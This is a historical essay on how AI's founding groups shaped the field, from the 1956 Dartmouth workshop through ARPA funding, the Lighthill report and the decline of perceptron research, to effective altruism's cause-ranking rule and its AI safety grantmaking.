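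On 26 May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison eleven names. Six people were to stay for the whole period: McCarthy, Minsky, Ray Solomonoff, MacKay, John Holland and Julian Bigelow. Shannon, Rochester and Selfridge would come for four weeks, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon for two. Bigelow had collaborated with Wiener, so his inclusion is strange if the group wanted no cyberneticians.

The table shows which surviving lists include each of eight people with ties to cybernetics. The last column is a mailing list that McCarthy drew up in September 1956.

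| Person | Named in June 1955 | May 1956 list | Ray Solomonoff's list of those present | More's list | Mailing list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bigelow | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ashby | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| McCulloch | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MacKay | Possibly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Von Neumann | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Pitts | No | No | No | Yes | No |
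| Wiener | No | No | No | Yes | No |

More's list has 32 names, which he arranged by a mixture of "attendance, interest, centrality or suggested attendance." Wiener is thirtieth, just after Pitts. The list also includes MacKay and Holland, who stayed away, so it doesn't show that Wiener or Pitts came. Ray Solomonoff's list of twenty covers only people who attended, and Wiener is not on it. Solomonoff missed a few visitors, but he is very unlikely to have forgotten Wiener.

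McCarthy's mailing list is the best support from the time for his later account. *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence Problem* (1956) lists 47 people who might want to receive documents on the subject. It includes McCulloch and several others from MIT, where Wiener taught, but not Wiener himself.

Even so, Wiener's absence may have had little to do with McCarthy. Pitts is missing from the same lists, although the organisers had cited his work. Wiener had broken with McCulloch and might well have refused to attend a meeting with him. Grace Solomonoff reports no letter in which anyone invited Wiener or argued against inviting him. Von Neumann's absence is easier to explain, because he was dying of cancer.

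The organisers dropped the label "cybernetics," and McCarthy later said he had wanted to avoid the field's leader, Norbert Wiener. The cyberneticians Bigelow, Ashby and McCulloch still came, and Bigelow and Ashby led discussions.

### Eight weeks without a joint result

According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks and called it "a modest gamble." He described the subject as "mathematical models for thought," so the sponsor had not yet adopted the new name. Because the Rockefeller Foundation had also funded Wiener's earlier work with Rosenblueth, McCarthy had no obvious need to hide a connection with cybernetics to get the money.

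The workshop ran from about 18 June to 17 August 1956. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout, and between three and about eight people came to a typical daily session. Trenchard More recorded attendance for two weeks in July. In the first week, the same four people met every day. The busiest day was Tuesday 24 July, when seven people came, including Ashby and McCulloch.

Ashby had spoken the day before about his homeostat, an electromechanical device that reconnects its own circuits until it reaches a stable state. Ray Solomonoff noted that it had no memory of earlier solutions, so if it learned to handle one situation and then another, returning to the first took as long as before. The time it needed also grew exponentially with the number of units, as More noted. Their criticisms were technical, like those Ashby had faced at the Macy conference in 1952. This suggests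 that the participants treated cybernetic work as a rival approach worth discussing.

The organisers never agreed on a joint project. On 7 August McCarthy asked the group about working on chess together. Minsky was "very much against chess" and wanted more interest in his own idea, a program that would prove geometry theorems by looking at diagrams. Rochester preferred problems from a probability textbook. Shannon liked chess but doubted that it had much to do with artificial intelligence, and Selfridge was unenthusiastic but willing.

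The participants also didn't produce a report, although Solomonoff kept notebooks. McCarthy wanted several speakers from the workshop to present papers at a symposium of the Institute of Radio Engineers that September, but he missed a deadline. Only two related papers appeared in the proceedings. Newell and Simon described the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, and Rochester and colleagues reported neural network simulations of Hebb's theory that nerve cells form working groups.

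Participants disagreed about how useful the summer had been. Trenchard More thought many of the others had influenced him. Ray Solomonoff wrote that the project "wasn't very suggestive," though he had met some interesting people and learned "how poor most thought in this field is." McCarthy recalled in 1987 that people who were already working on artificial intelligence mostly continued as before, and that those who weren't did not take it up.

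### Three shifts in research

Grace Solomonoff connects the workshop with three lasting changes: a move from neural and numerical methods towards symbolic ones, a move from general learning towards specific problems, and a split between deductive and probabilistic methods. The workshop may have caused each change or merely reflected one already under way.

Historians most often credit Dartmouth with the move towards symbols. Grace Solomonoff cites Kline's *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011) for the view that symbolic information processing replaced the brain modelling associated with cybernetics. But Newell and Simon had begun their work in 1954, by McCarthy's reckoning, and had simulated the Logic Theorist on paper about six months before they arrived. Rochester was already losing patience with neural simulation in August 1955,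 when he wrote in the workshop proposal that there were "too many unknown links between the activity of neurons and problem solving." In the same proposal, McCarthy planned to study how machines could use language, because he thought simple trial and error would never produce complicated behaviour.

Of the people at the workshop, Minsky is the most likely to have been changed by it. He arrived with a plan for a learning machine and spent much of the summer discussing Ray Solomonoff's paper on induction, which described how a machine might predict new patterns of symbols from old ones. In a tribute after Solomonoff's death, Minsky wrote that these ideas "completely replaced my older approach," meaning his work on neural networks. If his account is accurate, the workshop changed the thinking of a very influential person. However, Minsky was praising a dead friend more than fifty years later,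 and Grace Solomonoff says she tells the story from Ray's point of view. The two men were also friends before the workshop and would probably have discussed the paper anyway.

The timing in the wider field also counts against Dartmouth having had a large effect. *Conjoined Twins* (2023), a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, refers to a citation analysis in which neural networks were the more prominent approach through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, and fell well behind symbolic work only in the 1970s and 1980s. If Dartmouth had caused this shift, it should have come sooner.

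The second shift, towards specific problems, had also started before the workshop. Arthur Samuel was already working on a program for checkers and Alex Bernstein on one for chess, and in 1955 Rochester had planned to tackle "some limited class of problems" next. Ray Solomonoff objected that a machine confined to one system of logic would learn only about that system, which would probably not help it with trigonometry. He wanted to work lightly on many problems that humans can solve, to find out what those problems have in common.

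Hardly anyone followed him. Grace Solomonoff suggests this was partly because researchers needed to show sponsors that their techniques were useful, and a program that does one hard thing well makes a better demonstration. A different group of attendees would have faced the same pressure.

The workshop did start one project. Rochester liked Minsky's geometry idea and passed it to Herbert Gelernter, a new physics PhD who joined him at IBM in September 1956 and had a working theorem prover by 1959. McCarthy advised Gelernter's project on a programming language for handling lists of symbols, an idea he had taken from Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw. The resulting language couldn't do what McCarthy wanted, so he started work on Lisp in autumn 1958, and it became one of the main languages of artificial intelligence. We can therefore trace an idea from a discussion at Dartmouth to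 a later change in how people worked, which we can't do for most claims about founding meetings.

The notes show that the participants disagreed about the third shift, between deduction and probability, and had mostly made up their minds. McCarthy thought probabilistic methods would create too many possibilities to search. Selfridge said machines needed some statistics to learn. Ray Solomonoff was the only participant to concentrate entirely on probability, and he worried that one badly chosen example could permanently mislead a machine that relied on strict logic.

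McCarthy then helped the side he disagreed with. Solomonoff asked him how to predict the continuation of a long sequence of symbols that described events in the world. The next day McCarthy asked him to imagine finding, in an old house, a computer that had printed the sequence correctly so far, and suggested that he would bet on the next symbol it printed. This contributed to Solomonoff's later theory of algorithmic probability, in which one predicts how a sequence continues by considering all the programs that would print what has appeared so far. Shorter programs count more, because each additional bit of length halves a program's weight.

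Probability stayed unpopular in artificial intelligence for decades, as Grace Solomonoff describes in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026). The workshop probably did little to cause this, because most participants already preferred deduction when they arrived. Her husband Ray's paper missed the September proceedings because McCarthy was late, and he had no university post from which to promote it. These disadvantages hindered his own work but don't explain the others' preference for deduction.

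### The slow success of the name

Many participants disliked the term "artificial intelligence," according to the passage from McCorduck that Artzi reproduces. Artzi also quotes Margaret Boden, a historian of cognitive science, who lists the alternatives proposed at the meeting, including cybernetics, automata studies and machine intelligence. Newell and Simon, who had the most advanced program at the workshop, preferred "complex information processing" and used it for some years afterwards. In Britain, the organisers of a major 1958 symposium titled it "Mechanization of Thought Processes."

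McCarthy remarked in 1987 that the organisations that resisted the name longest "didn't contribute much to the subject." But people who win an argument over a field's name also get to decide what counts as part of the field. His remark is also somewhat at odds with his praise for Newell and Simon, who also preferred a different name.

The name may have had one practical advantage. McCarthy recalled that in spring 1958 he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner at MIT that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence laboratory. Wiesner received the idea "enthusiastically rather than with a blank stare," which McCarthy credited to the Dartmouth project. But Wiesner had helped bring McCulloch to MIT and probably already saw the point of research on intelligent machines, so he might have welcomed the same request under an older name.

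In *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, Mitchell credits the Dartmouth meeting with distinguishing artificial intelligence from related efforts and defining its main areas of focus. It is hard to accept that the meeting defined those areas that summer, because the participants did not agree on a project. Even the separation from cybernetics was mostly in name in 1956. Haigh dates the firmer boundaries to the 1960s, when the field's leaders excluded some of the topics and approaches it had inherited from cybernetics and automata studies. By then McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon had their own laboratories and students.

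## Funding a few laboratories and rejecting a rival method: AI from 1958 to 1975

According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the US National Research Council's history of government support for computing, the laboratory that McCarthy and Minsky asked Wiesner for began with "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch." In return, they helped to supervise six mathematics students. By the late 1960s, the laboratory was one of four centres to which the American government gave large, long-running grants for AI. Over roughly the same period, most of the leading American builders of neural networks gave them up. Some of the same people were involved in both developments, which could suggest that the founders of symbolic AI used their position to get rid of a rival.

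### ARPA's money

Early AI research depended on industrial support and modest military grants. The Air Force paid for almost all of Newell and Simon's work on the Logic Theorist. IBM supported Rochester for a while, but an internal report from about 1960 strongly recommended against broad support for AI.

The scale of funding changed in 1962, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an Information Processing Techniques Office and put the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider in charge. The US Defense Department had created ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Licklider told the military that AI would improve its command-and-control systems, but he had the broader goal of getting people and computers to work together interactively. By 1965 the office had $15 million, which, according to the National Research Council, dwarfed what agencies such as the Office of Naval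 Research could spend on computing.

At MIT, Licklider's office paid for Project MAC, which was mainly about letting many people share one computer. The project had about $2.3 million a year, and roughly a third of it, about $770,000, went to AI with few specific objectives. McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and started a laboratory there. In 1965 ARPA increased Stanford's allocation enough for it to upgrade its computers and launch five large team projects. Newell, at Carnegie, later wrote that support of this kind "had not been in our wildest imaginings." The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which was separate from the university, became the fourth centre in 1966. The National Research Council also names nine universities in a second tier, which does not include Cornell, where the best-known advocate of neural networks worked.

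Very few people made these decisions. The National Science Foundation asked other scientists to review proposals, but an ARPA programme manager only had to convince the head of his office and the director of the agency. The heads of the office could pick their own successors. Licklider chose Ivan Sutherland, whom he had met when Sutherland was a graduate student at MIT. Robert Taylor, who took over in 1966, could not remember the office ever paying for one person's work. He said it preferred teams because individuals could find support elsewhere.

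An academic in computing who failed to interest ARPA would have struggled to find another large grant. The federal government provided the vast majority of university research funds in the field, according to the National Research Council. The National Science Foundation's computing office had $12.8 million in 1967, but it spent $11.3 million of that on computing services for universities.

ARPA's definition of AI did not exclude neural networks. Licklider and his immediate successors counted pattern recognition as part of AI, and that was what the neural networks of the time did. ARPA also paid for at least one unfashionable method. In 1971 it committed $3 million a year for five years to speech recognition, and much of the work took place at Carnegie. There James and Janet Baker built a system that used only the probabilities of sounds and word sequences, with no rules of grammar. A later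 writer called their approach "way out of step with the mainstream" at Carnegie, but it soon outperformed competing systems. So ARPA could support a rival method, at least when its proponents already worked in a favoured laboratory.

The National Research Council's account relies mostly on published histories and interviews with leaders of the AI centres, and draws little from the agencies' own records. It is therefore a better guide to what the recipients did with the money than to which applicants ARPA turned away.

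### Fleck's study and McCarthy's reply

In "Development and Establishment in AI," a chapter of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, the sociologist James Fleck traced how AI's institutions and government funding developed in Britain and America. In his review of the book, McCarthy corrected several details but accepted that the American pioneers had met one another early, formed lasting research groups and become the authorities in the field, adding that it was "hard to see how it could have been otherwise."

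McCarthy was right that every new field has early entrants and that some of them will become its authorities. But there is a founder effect only if their authority changed which ideas were considered afterwards. He came close to this point when he complained that a fuller history would mention the "also-rans," who dropped out after their ideas failed or won no acceptance. Such a history would help to show how many of them had bad ideas and how many only lacked support.

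McCarthy also thought AI would have developed "much more slowly" if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and other established scientists to give them National Science Foundation money. ARPA scarcely consulted such people. He attributed this partly to luck, since ARPA had new money just when he and his colleagues were ready to ask for it, and partly to Licklider. In Europe, he wrote, AI had long depended on "crumbs left by the more established sciences." New PhDs there could not start their own research, and the heads of laboratories were often older people who had built their reputations in other fields.

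McCarthy had benefited from ARPA's generous funding, so he was not a neutral judge of it, but his claim is plausible. However, the arrangement that protected AI from sceptical physicists also meant that few outsiders could overrule the group if it misjudged an idea.

### Britain and the Lighthill report

Britain offers a partial test of McCarthy's argument, because outsiders controlled the money there. The Science Research Council was the main source of funds for British university science. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI to help him decide on grant requests. Lighthill was famous for his work on fluid motion and said he had no previous acquaintance with AI.

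His report appeared in 1973. Lighthill sorted the research into three categories:

- A, advanced automation, meaning practical applications;
- B, building robots, which he also treated as a bridge between the other two;
- C, studies of the central nervous system, including computer models of it.

Lighthill approved of A in principle but thought B was worthwhile only so far as it helped A or C. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* objects mainly that this scheme had no place for what AI researchers chiefly did, or should do, which was to study how to represent information and solve problems, whatever the application and whether the solver was a person or a machine. Lighthill's categories in effect excluded the field's main subject, much as the Edinburgh anatomists had defined away that of phrenology, and he then reported that little of the field remained.

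McCarthy conceded, however, that AI had been "only moderately successful" and that some inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed. He added that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how. A well-informed reviewer might therefore also have recommended caution.

British AI, mainly robotics, suffered cuts after the report, according to Fleck, whom Mikel Olazaran cites in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). The report's effect in America is less clear. The Defense Department set up its own panel, which included leading AI researchers, and ARPA then moved money out of robotics and towards military applications. Fleck thought the report had considerably sharpened the focus of AI research, but the AI researcher Saul Amarel said "it didn't affect this country." American funders were already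 under pressure to show results. In 1969 Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research with a "direct and apparent" military use.

Even so, ARPA's payments to MIT, Carnegie and Stanford hardly fell. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes an AI community that grew steadily through the 1970s despite its failures. This fits McCarthy's view that a field is safer when its funders know it and believe in it.

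The British outsiders differed in more than their harshness. Lighthill's report put computer models of the nervous system in their own category, and Olazaran observes that it gave research resembling neural networks as much attention as symbolic AI. In America, symbolic AI was much more clearly dominant by then.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, the best-known neural network of the period, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The Office of Naval Research paid for the work and announced it to the press in 1958.

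The first large machine, the Mark 1, had a "retina" of 400 points in a 20-by-20 square. It also had 512 association units, each of which received signals from up to 40 points and was linked to eight output units. The links from the retina never changed, but each link to an output unit had an adjustable strength, or weight. An output unit added up the weights of its links from active association units and fired if the total exceeded a threshold.

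The experimenter trained the machine by showing it patterns one at a time and changing the weights whenever it gave a wrong answer. Rosenblatt claimed that if any set of weights would sort the patterns correctly, this procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections. Minsky, who had attended the same high school as Rosenblatt, later said that he had not believed this at first. Rosenblatt's claim turned out to be true, and Minsky began to wonder which tasks such a machine could not do.

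Newspapers made extravagant claims for the perceptron. One Oklahoma paper called it a Frankenstein monster, and Rosenblatt complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds." His critics said that he exaggerated too, but in print he was frank about the machine's weaknesses. A perceptron that had learned to recognise a square on the left of its retina would not recognise one on the right, because it responded to overlap rather than shape. In a 1962 book, Rosenblatt listed fifteen unsolved problems. The two he found most baffling were how to separate a figure from its background and how to recognise abstract relations, such as one shape lying inside another.

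### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who came to MIT in 1963, spent several years working out the limits of perceptrons. Their book, *Perceptrons*, appeared in 1969.

The smallest example of such a limit needs only one unit with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either 0 or 1. The unit has weights w1 and w2 and a threshold t, and it fires when w1·x1 + w2·x2 is greater than t. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the unit fires only when both inputs are on. Now suppose we want "exclusive-or," which means that the unit should fire when exactly one input is on. The weights and threshold must satisfy four conditions:

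- with neither input on, the unit stays off, so 0 ≤ t;
- with only the first on, it fires, so w1 > t;
- with only the second on, it fires, so w2 > t;
- with both on, it stays off, so w1 + w2 ≤ t.

The second and third conditions together give w1 + w2 > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w1 + w2 > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find them.

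Adding one unit between the inputs and the output removes the difficulty. This "hidden" unit, h, fires only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the total reaching the output unit.

| x1 | x2 | h (fires if x1 + x2 > 1.5) | Total at output (x1 + x2 − 2h) | Output (fires if total > 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

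Researchers knew about the exclusive-or problem long before 1969, although people sometimes describe it as the discovery that discredited the perceptron. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used it to explain both the perceptron's limitation and the remedy.

Minsky and Papert's results were far more general. They considered perceptrons with association units, like Rosenblatt's, and asked how many points of the retina the unit with the most connections would need to be connected to. To tell whether the number of active points is odd or even, a perceptron needs at least one unit connected to every point. On the Mark 1, that unit would have needed 400 connections, ten times Rosenblatt's limit. (Exclusive-or is the same problem on a retina of two points.) To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, a perceptron needs a unit whose number of connections grows without limit as the retina gets larger.

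One of their proofs about figures in one piece relies on much the same contradiction as exclusive-or. Suppose that each association unit sees only a small circle of the retina, and that a figure in two separate pieces is too long for any unit to see both ends. The figure can be drawn so that a change at the left end joins the pieces, a change at the right end also joins them, and both changes together leave two pieces again. Let S be the total at the output unit for the original figure, and let L and R be the amounts that the left and right changes add. The perceptron must keep S at or below the threshold and get both S + L and S + R above it, so L must be positive. But then S + L + R is larger than S + R, so the perceptron also fires for the figure with both changes and wrongly reports that it is in one piece.

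Rosenblatt's side conceded that perceptrons were bad at these tasks but disputed whether it mattered. His colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a model of human perception need not either. This is a good defence of the perceptron as psychology but a weaker one as engineering, because Minsky and Papert had shown that short programs on ordinary computers could easily handle both problems.

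Block also wrote that perceptron researchers regarded the simple machine as a "temporary handhold" on the way to networks with more layers and with feedback. Minsky and Papert had proved very little about such networks. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. The networks that revived the field in the 1980s showed their judgement was wrong.

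### The controversy

Many AI researchers nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless, a conclusion the theorems did not support. Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants, tried to explain why. In his account, symbolic AI already had laboratories, computers and ARPA's backing by 1969, while Rosenblatt was isolated and had too few allies to make his own reading prevail. His later article in *Social Studies of Science* ties the "official" interpretation of the book to symbolic AI's authority structure and how it allocated resources.

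Minsky and Papert were concerned about research funding. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural-network researchers were seeking funds for bigger machines although they "didn't seem to be going anywhere." Papert wrote in 1988 that there had been "some hostility in the energy behind the research," and that part of the motive was that misleading attempts to apply neural networks were using up funds and effort. He also protested that more than half of their book reported things perceptrons could do, and that the AI community had appropriated it as a proof that neural networks were universally bad. Papert's admission of hostility is more credible because he made it after neural networks had come back, when he had good reason to play down his part in their rejection.

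Symbolic researchers also had an intellectual reason for their lack of interest. In his review of the Lighthill report, McCarthy noted that Minsky's 1954 doctoral thesis had shown that almost any proposed model of a nerve cell could serve as a building block for a universal computer. McCarthy inferred that the structure of nerve cells reveals nothing about which higher mental processes are possible. On that view, researchers who want to understand reasoning should study it directly and ignore the cells. But the argument covers only what a network can compute in principle, not whether some kinds of machine learn more easily than others, the question that was the main reason for building perceptrons.

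Olazaran follows a school of sociology that treats one side's technical superiority as a result of how a controversy ends, and therefore not as an explanation for it. This assumption limits his approach because it rules out the conclusion that neural networks declined because they worked badly, although several of the people he interviewed said that this was more or less what happened.

### Why neural-network work declined

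Three American groups did most of the work that Olazaran describes, and two of them had stopped before the book came out.

| Group | Machine | When it stopped | Reasons members gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernard Widrow, Stanford University | Madaline | About 1965–66 | No way to train several layers; success with other applications |
| Charles Rosen and Nils Nilsson, SRI | Minos | About 1966 | The same training problem; money running out; growing interest in symbolic AI |
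| Frank Rosenblatt, Cornell | Perceptron | Never; he died in July 1971 | |

The book therefore cannot have caused the first two departures. Its arguments may have contributed, because Minsky had been making similar points at conferences since the late 1950s and had consulted for SRI a couple of times. Newell, writing as a historian of AI, thought the separation of symbolic AI from its rivals was "essentially complete by 1965." After 1969 the book probably had more effect on people deciding whether to enter the field. Stephen Grossberg, who studied neural networks as a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered "political hostility" from Minsky and Papert. He was one of those they had discouraged, so he may have remembered the worst of it, but his account agrees with Papert's.

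The evidence is strongest for the lack of a training method. In a network with one layer of adjustable weights, the weights that contributed to a wrong answer are easy to identify. With two such layers, the error may come from the second layer or from any of the units that feed it, and nobody had a reliable rule for working out how much each had contributed. In 1962 Widrow described a procedure that first adjusted whichever units in the first layer needed the least change. He reported success with a network of three units feeding a fourth, but he could not guarantee that the method would work in general. "We tried to adapt multilayer networks," he told Olazaran, and "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded." Meanwhile his rule for single layers worked very well in antennas that tuned out interference, and engineers at Bell Laboratories later used it to cancel echoes on telephone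 lines.

Widrow was speaking after other researchers had solved the problem, which may have made it look more decisive than it seemed at the time. But documents from the period support his account. Hawkins pointed out in 1961 that nobody had a general rule for training the intermediate layers, Rosenblatt put the problem on his 1962 list, and Nilsson described it in a 1965 book. At least three groups tried and failed to solve it while they still had money.

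The evidence on funding is weaker because it consists mostly of memories, and they conflict. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that the office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. If he was right, AI at MIT received at least fifteen times as much each year as the Navy could give Rosenblatt. But Richard O'Brien, who headed biological sciences at Cornell, said at a memorial tribute in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" until the Mansfield Amendment. Both may be correct, because Rosenblatt was also running experiments on memory in rats, and O'Brien may have been adding up grants from several agencies.

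Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. He said Rosenblatt was not offering practical results, and that neither ARPA nor the National Science Foundation gave him what he needed. Rosenblatt also had no security clearance, apparently because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War, though Marshall Yovits, who managed his early Navy grants, said the Navy worked with him anyway. These reasons could explain his lack of funding without a campaign by the founders of symbolic AI. The Mansfield Amendment came too late to explain his difficulties in the mid-1960s. It passed in the same year that *Perceptrons* appeared, so their effects on the last two years of his life are hard to separate.

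SRI provides the most direct evidence that a background in neural networks harmed a funding application. Rosen recalled that when his group proposed a mobile robot to ARPA, they had to sell it to "people who didn't like perceptrons." This took between a year and a half and two years. The group got the money, built the robot, Shakey, and became one of ARPA's four favoured centres. The grant is unlikely to have drawn its members away from neural networks, because they had dropped them before they knew whether ARPA would pay for anything else.

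Slow hardware is the hardest cause to separate from the others. Yovits believed a large perceptron would have been pointless with the components of the time. The early neural networks stored their weights in analog form, and by about 1965 digital computers were the better choice for most purposes. Duede and Evans think this shift favoured symbolic methods. But access to computers also depended on money. Olazaran reports that symbolic AI researchers at the ARPA-funded centres monopolised computer resources, so the shortage of computing power was partly a result of ARPA's choices. A faster machine would not by itself have given Widrow a general training rule, but it might have helped someone find one sooner by making experiments easier to run.

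The work at Stanford and SRI probably ended mainly because researchers lacked a training method. The concentration of funds made symbolic AI an attractive field to move to, and the book made it harder to return. These causes reinforced one another, because as researchers left, fewer people were looking for a training method.

Rosenblatt continued his research, and in his last years he was working on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak. In the 1970s Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how nerve connections organise themselves into maps, and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland studied networks that store memories. Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari worked on neural networks in Japan. Those who continued in America included Grossberg, James Anderson and McCulloch's former colleague Jack Cowan. Minsky was therefore wrong when he said in 1981 that ten years had passed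 without another significant paper.

This international comparison gives some support to the idea that American funding and authority mattered. Researchers everywhere could read *Perceptrons*, and none of the early groups had left them a reliable way to train several layers, but Olazaran judges that neural-network research held up better in Europe than in the United States. He gives no counts of papers or grants, though, and of the twelve researchers he lists as examples, five were in Europe, five in America and two in Japan. Much of the European work was also closer to biology and psychology than to AI, so its supporters may have wanted different things from it. In both Europe and the United States, neural-network research survived the 1970s mostly by moving from AI into the study of the brain and behaviour.

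## Setting the criteria for what matters: effective altruism

ARPA's managers could deny funding to a method, but only one decision at a time. The founders of effective altruism wrote a general rule for ranking problems, and anyone who accepts it can leave out a whole subject without meeting or turning down the people who work on it.

In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) suggested to Alexander Berger, who runs the movement's largest funder, that American democracy might be falling apart and that philanthropists like him weren't investing in it. Berger replied that the country was very important globally and that his organisation did spend money there. He said it didn't spend more partly because the problem was "not as neglected" as others, a reason that didn't require him to criticise anyone's proposal.

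### The founders and their criteria

The movement's first organisations worked on global poverty. While working at a hedge fund, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld began looking for charities with good evidence behind them, and GiveWell grew out of that search. The Giving What We Can pledge originally committed people to giving a tenth of their income to fight poverty in developing countries. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd set up 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing a career that does good. That same year, the Oxford groups created the Centre for Effective Altruism as their shared parent organisation, and the movement took its name from it.

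Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, formed a partnership with GiveWell that became Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Karnofsky led the search for causes to spend this money on, and he and his colleagues looked for important, tractable and uncrowded ones. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford, gave the criteria a mathematical form in 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted a version of it for career advice. So a few people who knew one another decided what made a problem a priority.

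### How the rule works

The rule estimates how much good an extra dollar does by multiplying three ratios:

- scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved;
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources;
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars.

The share solved and the percentage increase cancel out, which leaves good done per extra dollar.

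Suppose two causes have the same scale and tractability. Solving 1% of either produces 10,000 years of healthy life, and a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of either. The first cause receives $10 million a year and the second receives $1 billion. An extra $1 million increases the first budget by 10%, which solves 1% of the problem and produces 10,000 healthy years. The same sum increases the second budget by 0.1%, which solves 0.01% of the problem and produces 100 healthy years. The first cause scores a hundred times as high, entirely because it has less money.

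This example assumes that tractability stays the same as a cause grows, so that each doubling of its budget solves about the same share of the problem. That is plausible for research, where people tend to do the most promising projects first. It fits poorly when only a large effort can solve the problem. If a campaign has to spend $50 million before any law changes, the first million achieves nothing, and a lack of other funding is then a reason not to give.

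Neglectedness also depends on how broadly someone defines a cause. Artificial intelligence as a whole had plenty of money in 2015, while research on preventing AI catastrophes had very little. American democracy looks crowded as a single cause, but some small part of it may have almost no funding. Whoever defines the causes therefore has a good deal of influence over their ranking, even before anyone calculates it.

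The choice of what counts as scale can matter even more. Consider three imaginary problems with equal tractability and funding:

- a disease that will kill 10 million people;
- a one-in-a-thousand chance that all 8 billion people alive will die;
- the suffering of 50 billion farmed animals, which someone might count as equal to a thousandth of a human life each.

Suppose also that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The table gives each problem's scale in millions of lives, not counting any descendants of the people the disease would kill.

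| Problem | Counting only people alive now | Also counting animals | Also counting future people, but not animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Extinction risk | 8 | 8 | 1,008 |
| Animal farming | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The facts are the same in all three columns, but each has a different problem at the top because it is based on a different answer to a moral question. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, and people who accept it will usually put extinction risks first.

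But a person can reach the same ranking without counting future people. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in ten gets 800 million in the first column, far ahead of the disease. A movement that turns from disease to extinction may therefore have changed its ethics or its forecasts, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone.

### Careers, conferences and grants

80,000 Hours publishes a list of the problems it considers most pressing and encourages readers to work on those near the top. In 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Readers interested in problems lower on the list will find less advice about them.

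The Centre for Effective Altruism selects who attends its main conferences, EA Global. Applicants describe their plans and their familiarity with the movement's ideas. Someone who works on a problem the movement ranks low may well get in, but has less reason to apply and fewer relevant people to meet there. The writer Scott Alexander argued in 2022 for opening the conferences to anyone who wanted to come.

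Money probably had the largest effect. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe how Karnofsky developed a programme on AI risk from 2016 and Open Philanthropy quickly became the main grantmaker in that area, with $330 million in grants by 2023. They point out that the field had no specialised degrees or established university programmes, so funders had to choose people without the usual signs of credibility. This made the funders' own views matter more.

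A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, according to the head of its AI safety work in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The organisation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for a new institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety. ARPA's programme managers once had similar freedom, which likewise allowed fast decisions but left them without outside checks.

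Applicants also adapt to the funder before they apply. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalled strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" If a charity drops a plan at that point, the funder may never learn that the plan existed. Lewars acknowledges that he has an interest in persuading people to give elsewhere, since he advises donors for a living and runs a small fund.

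### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving works on about a dozen causes, but AI has taken a growing share of its budget.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total giving | over $650 million | over $1 billion | about $2 billion expected |
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| AI share of total | about 26% | about 35% | about half |

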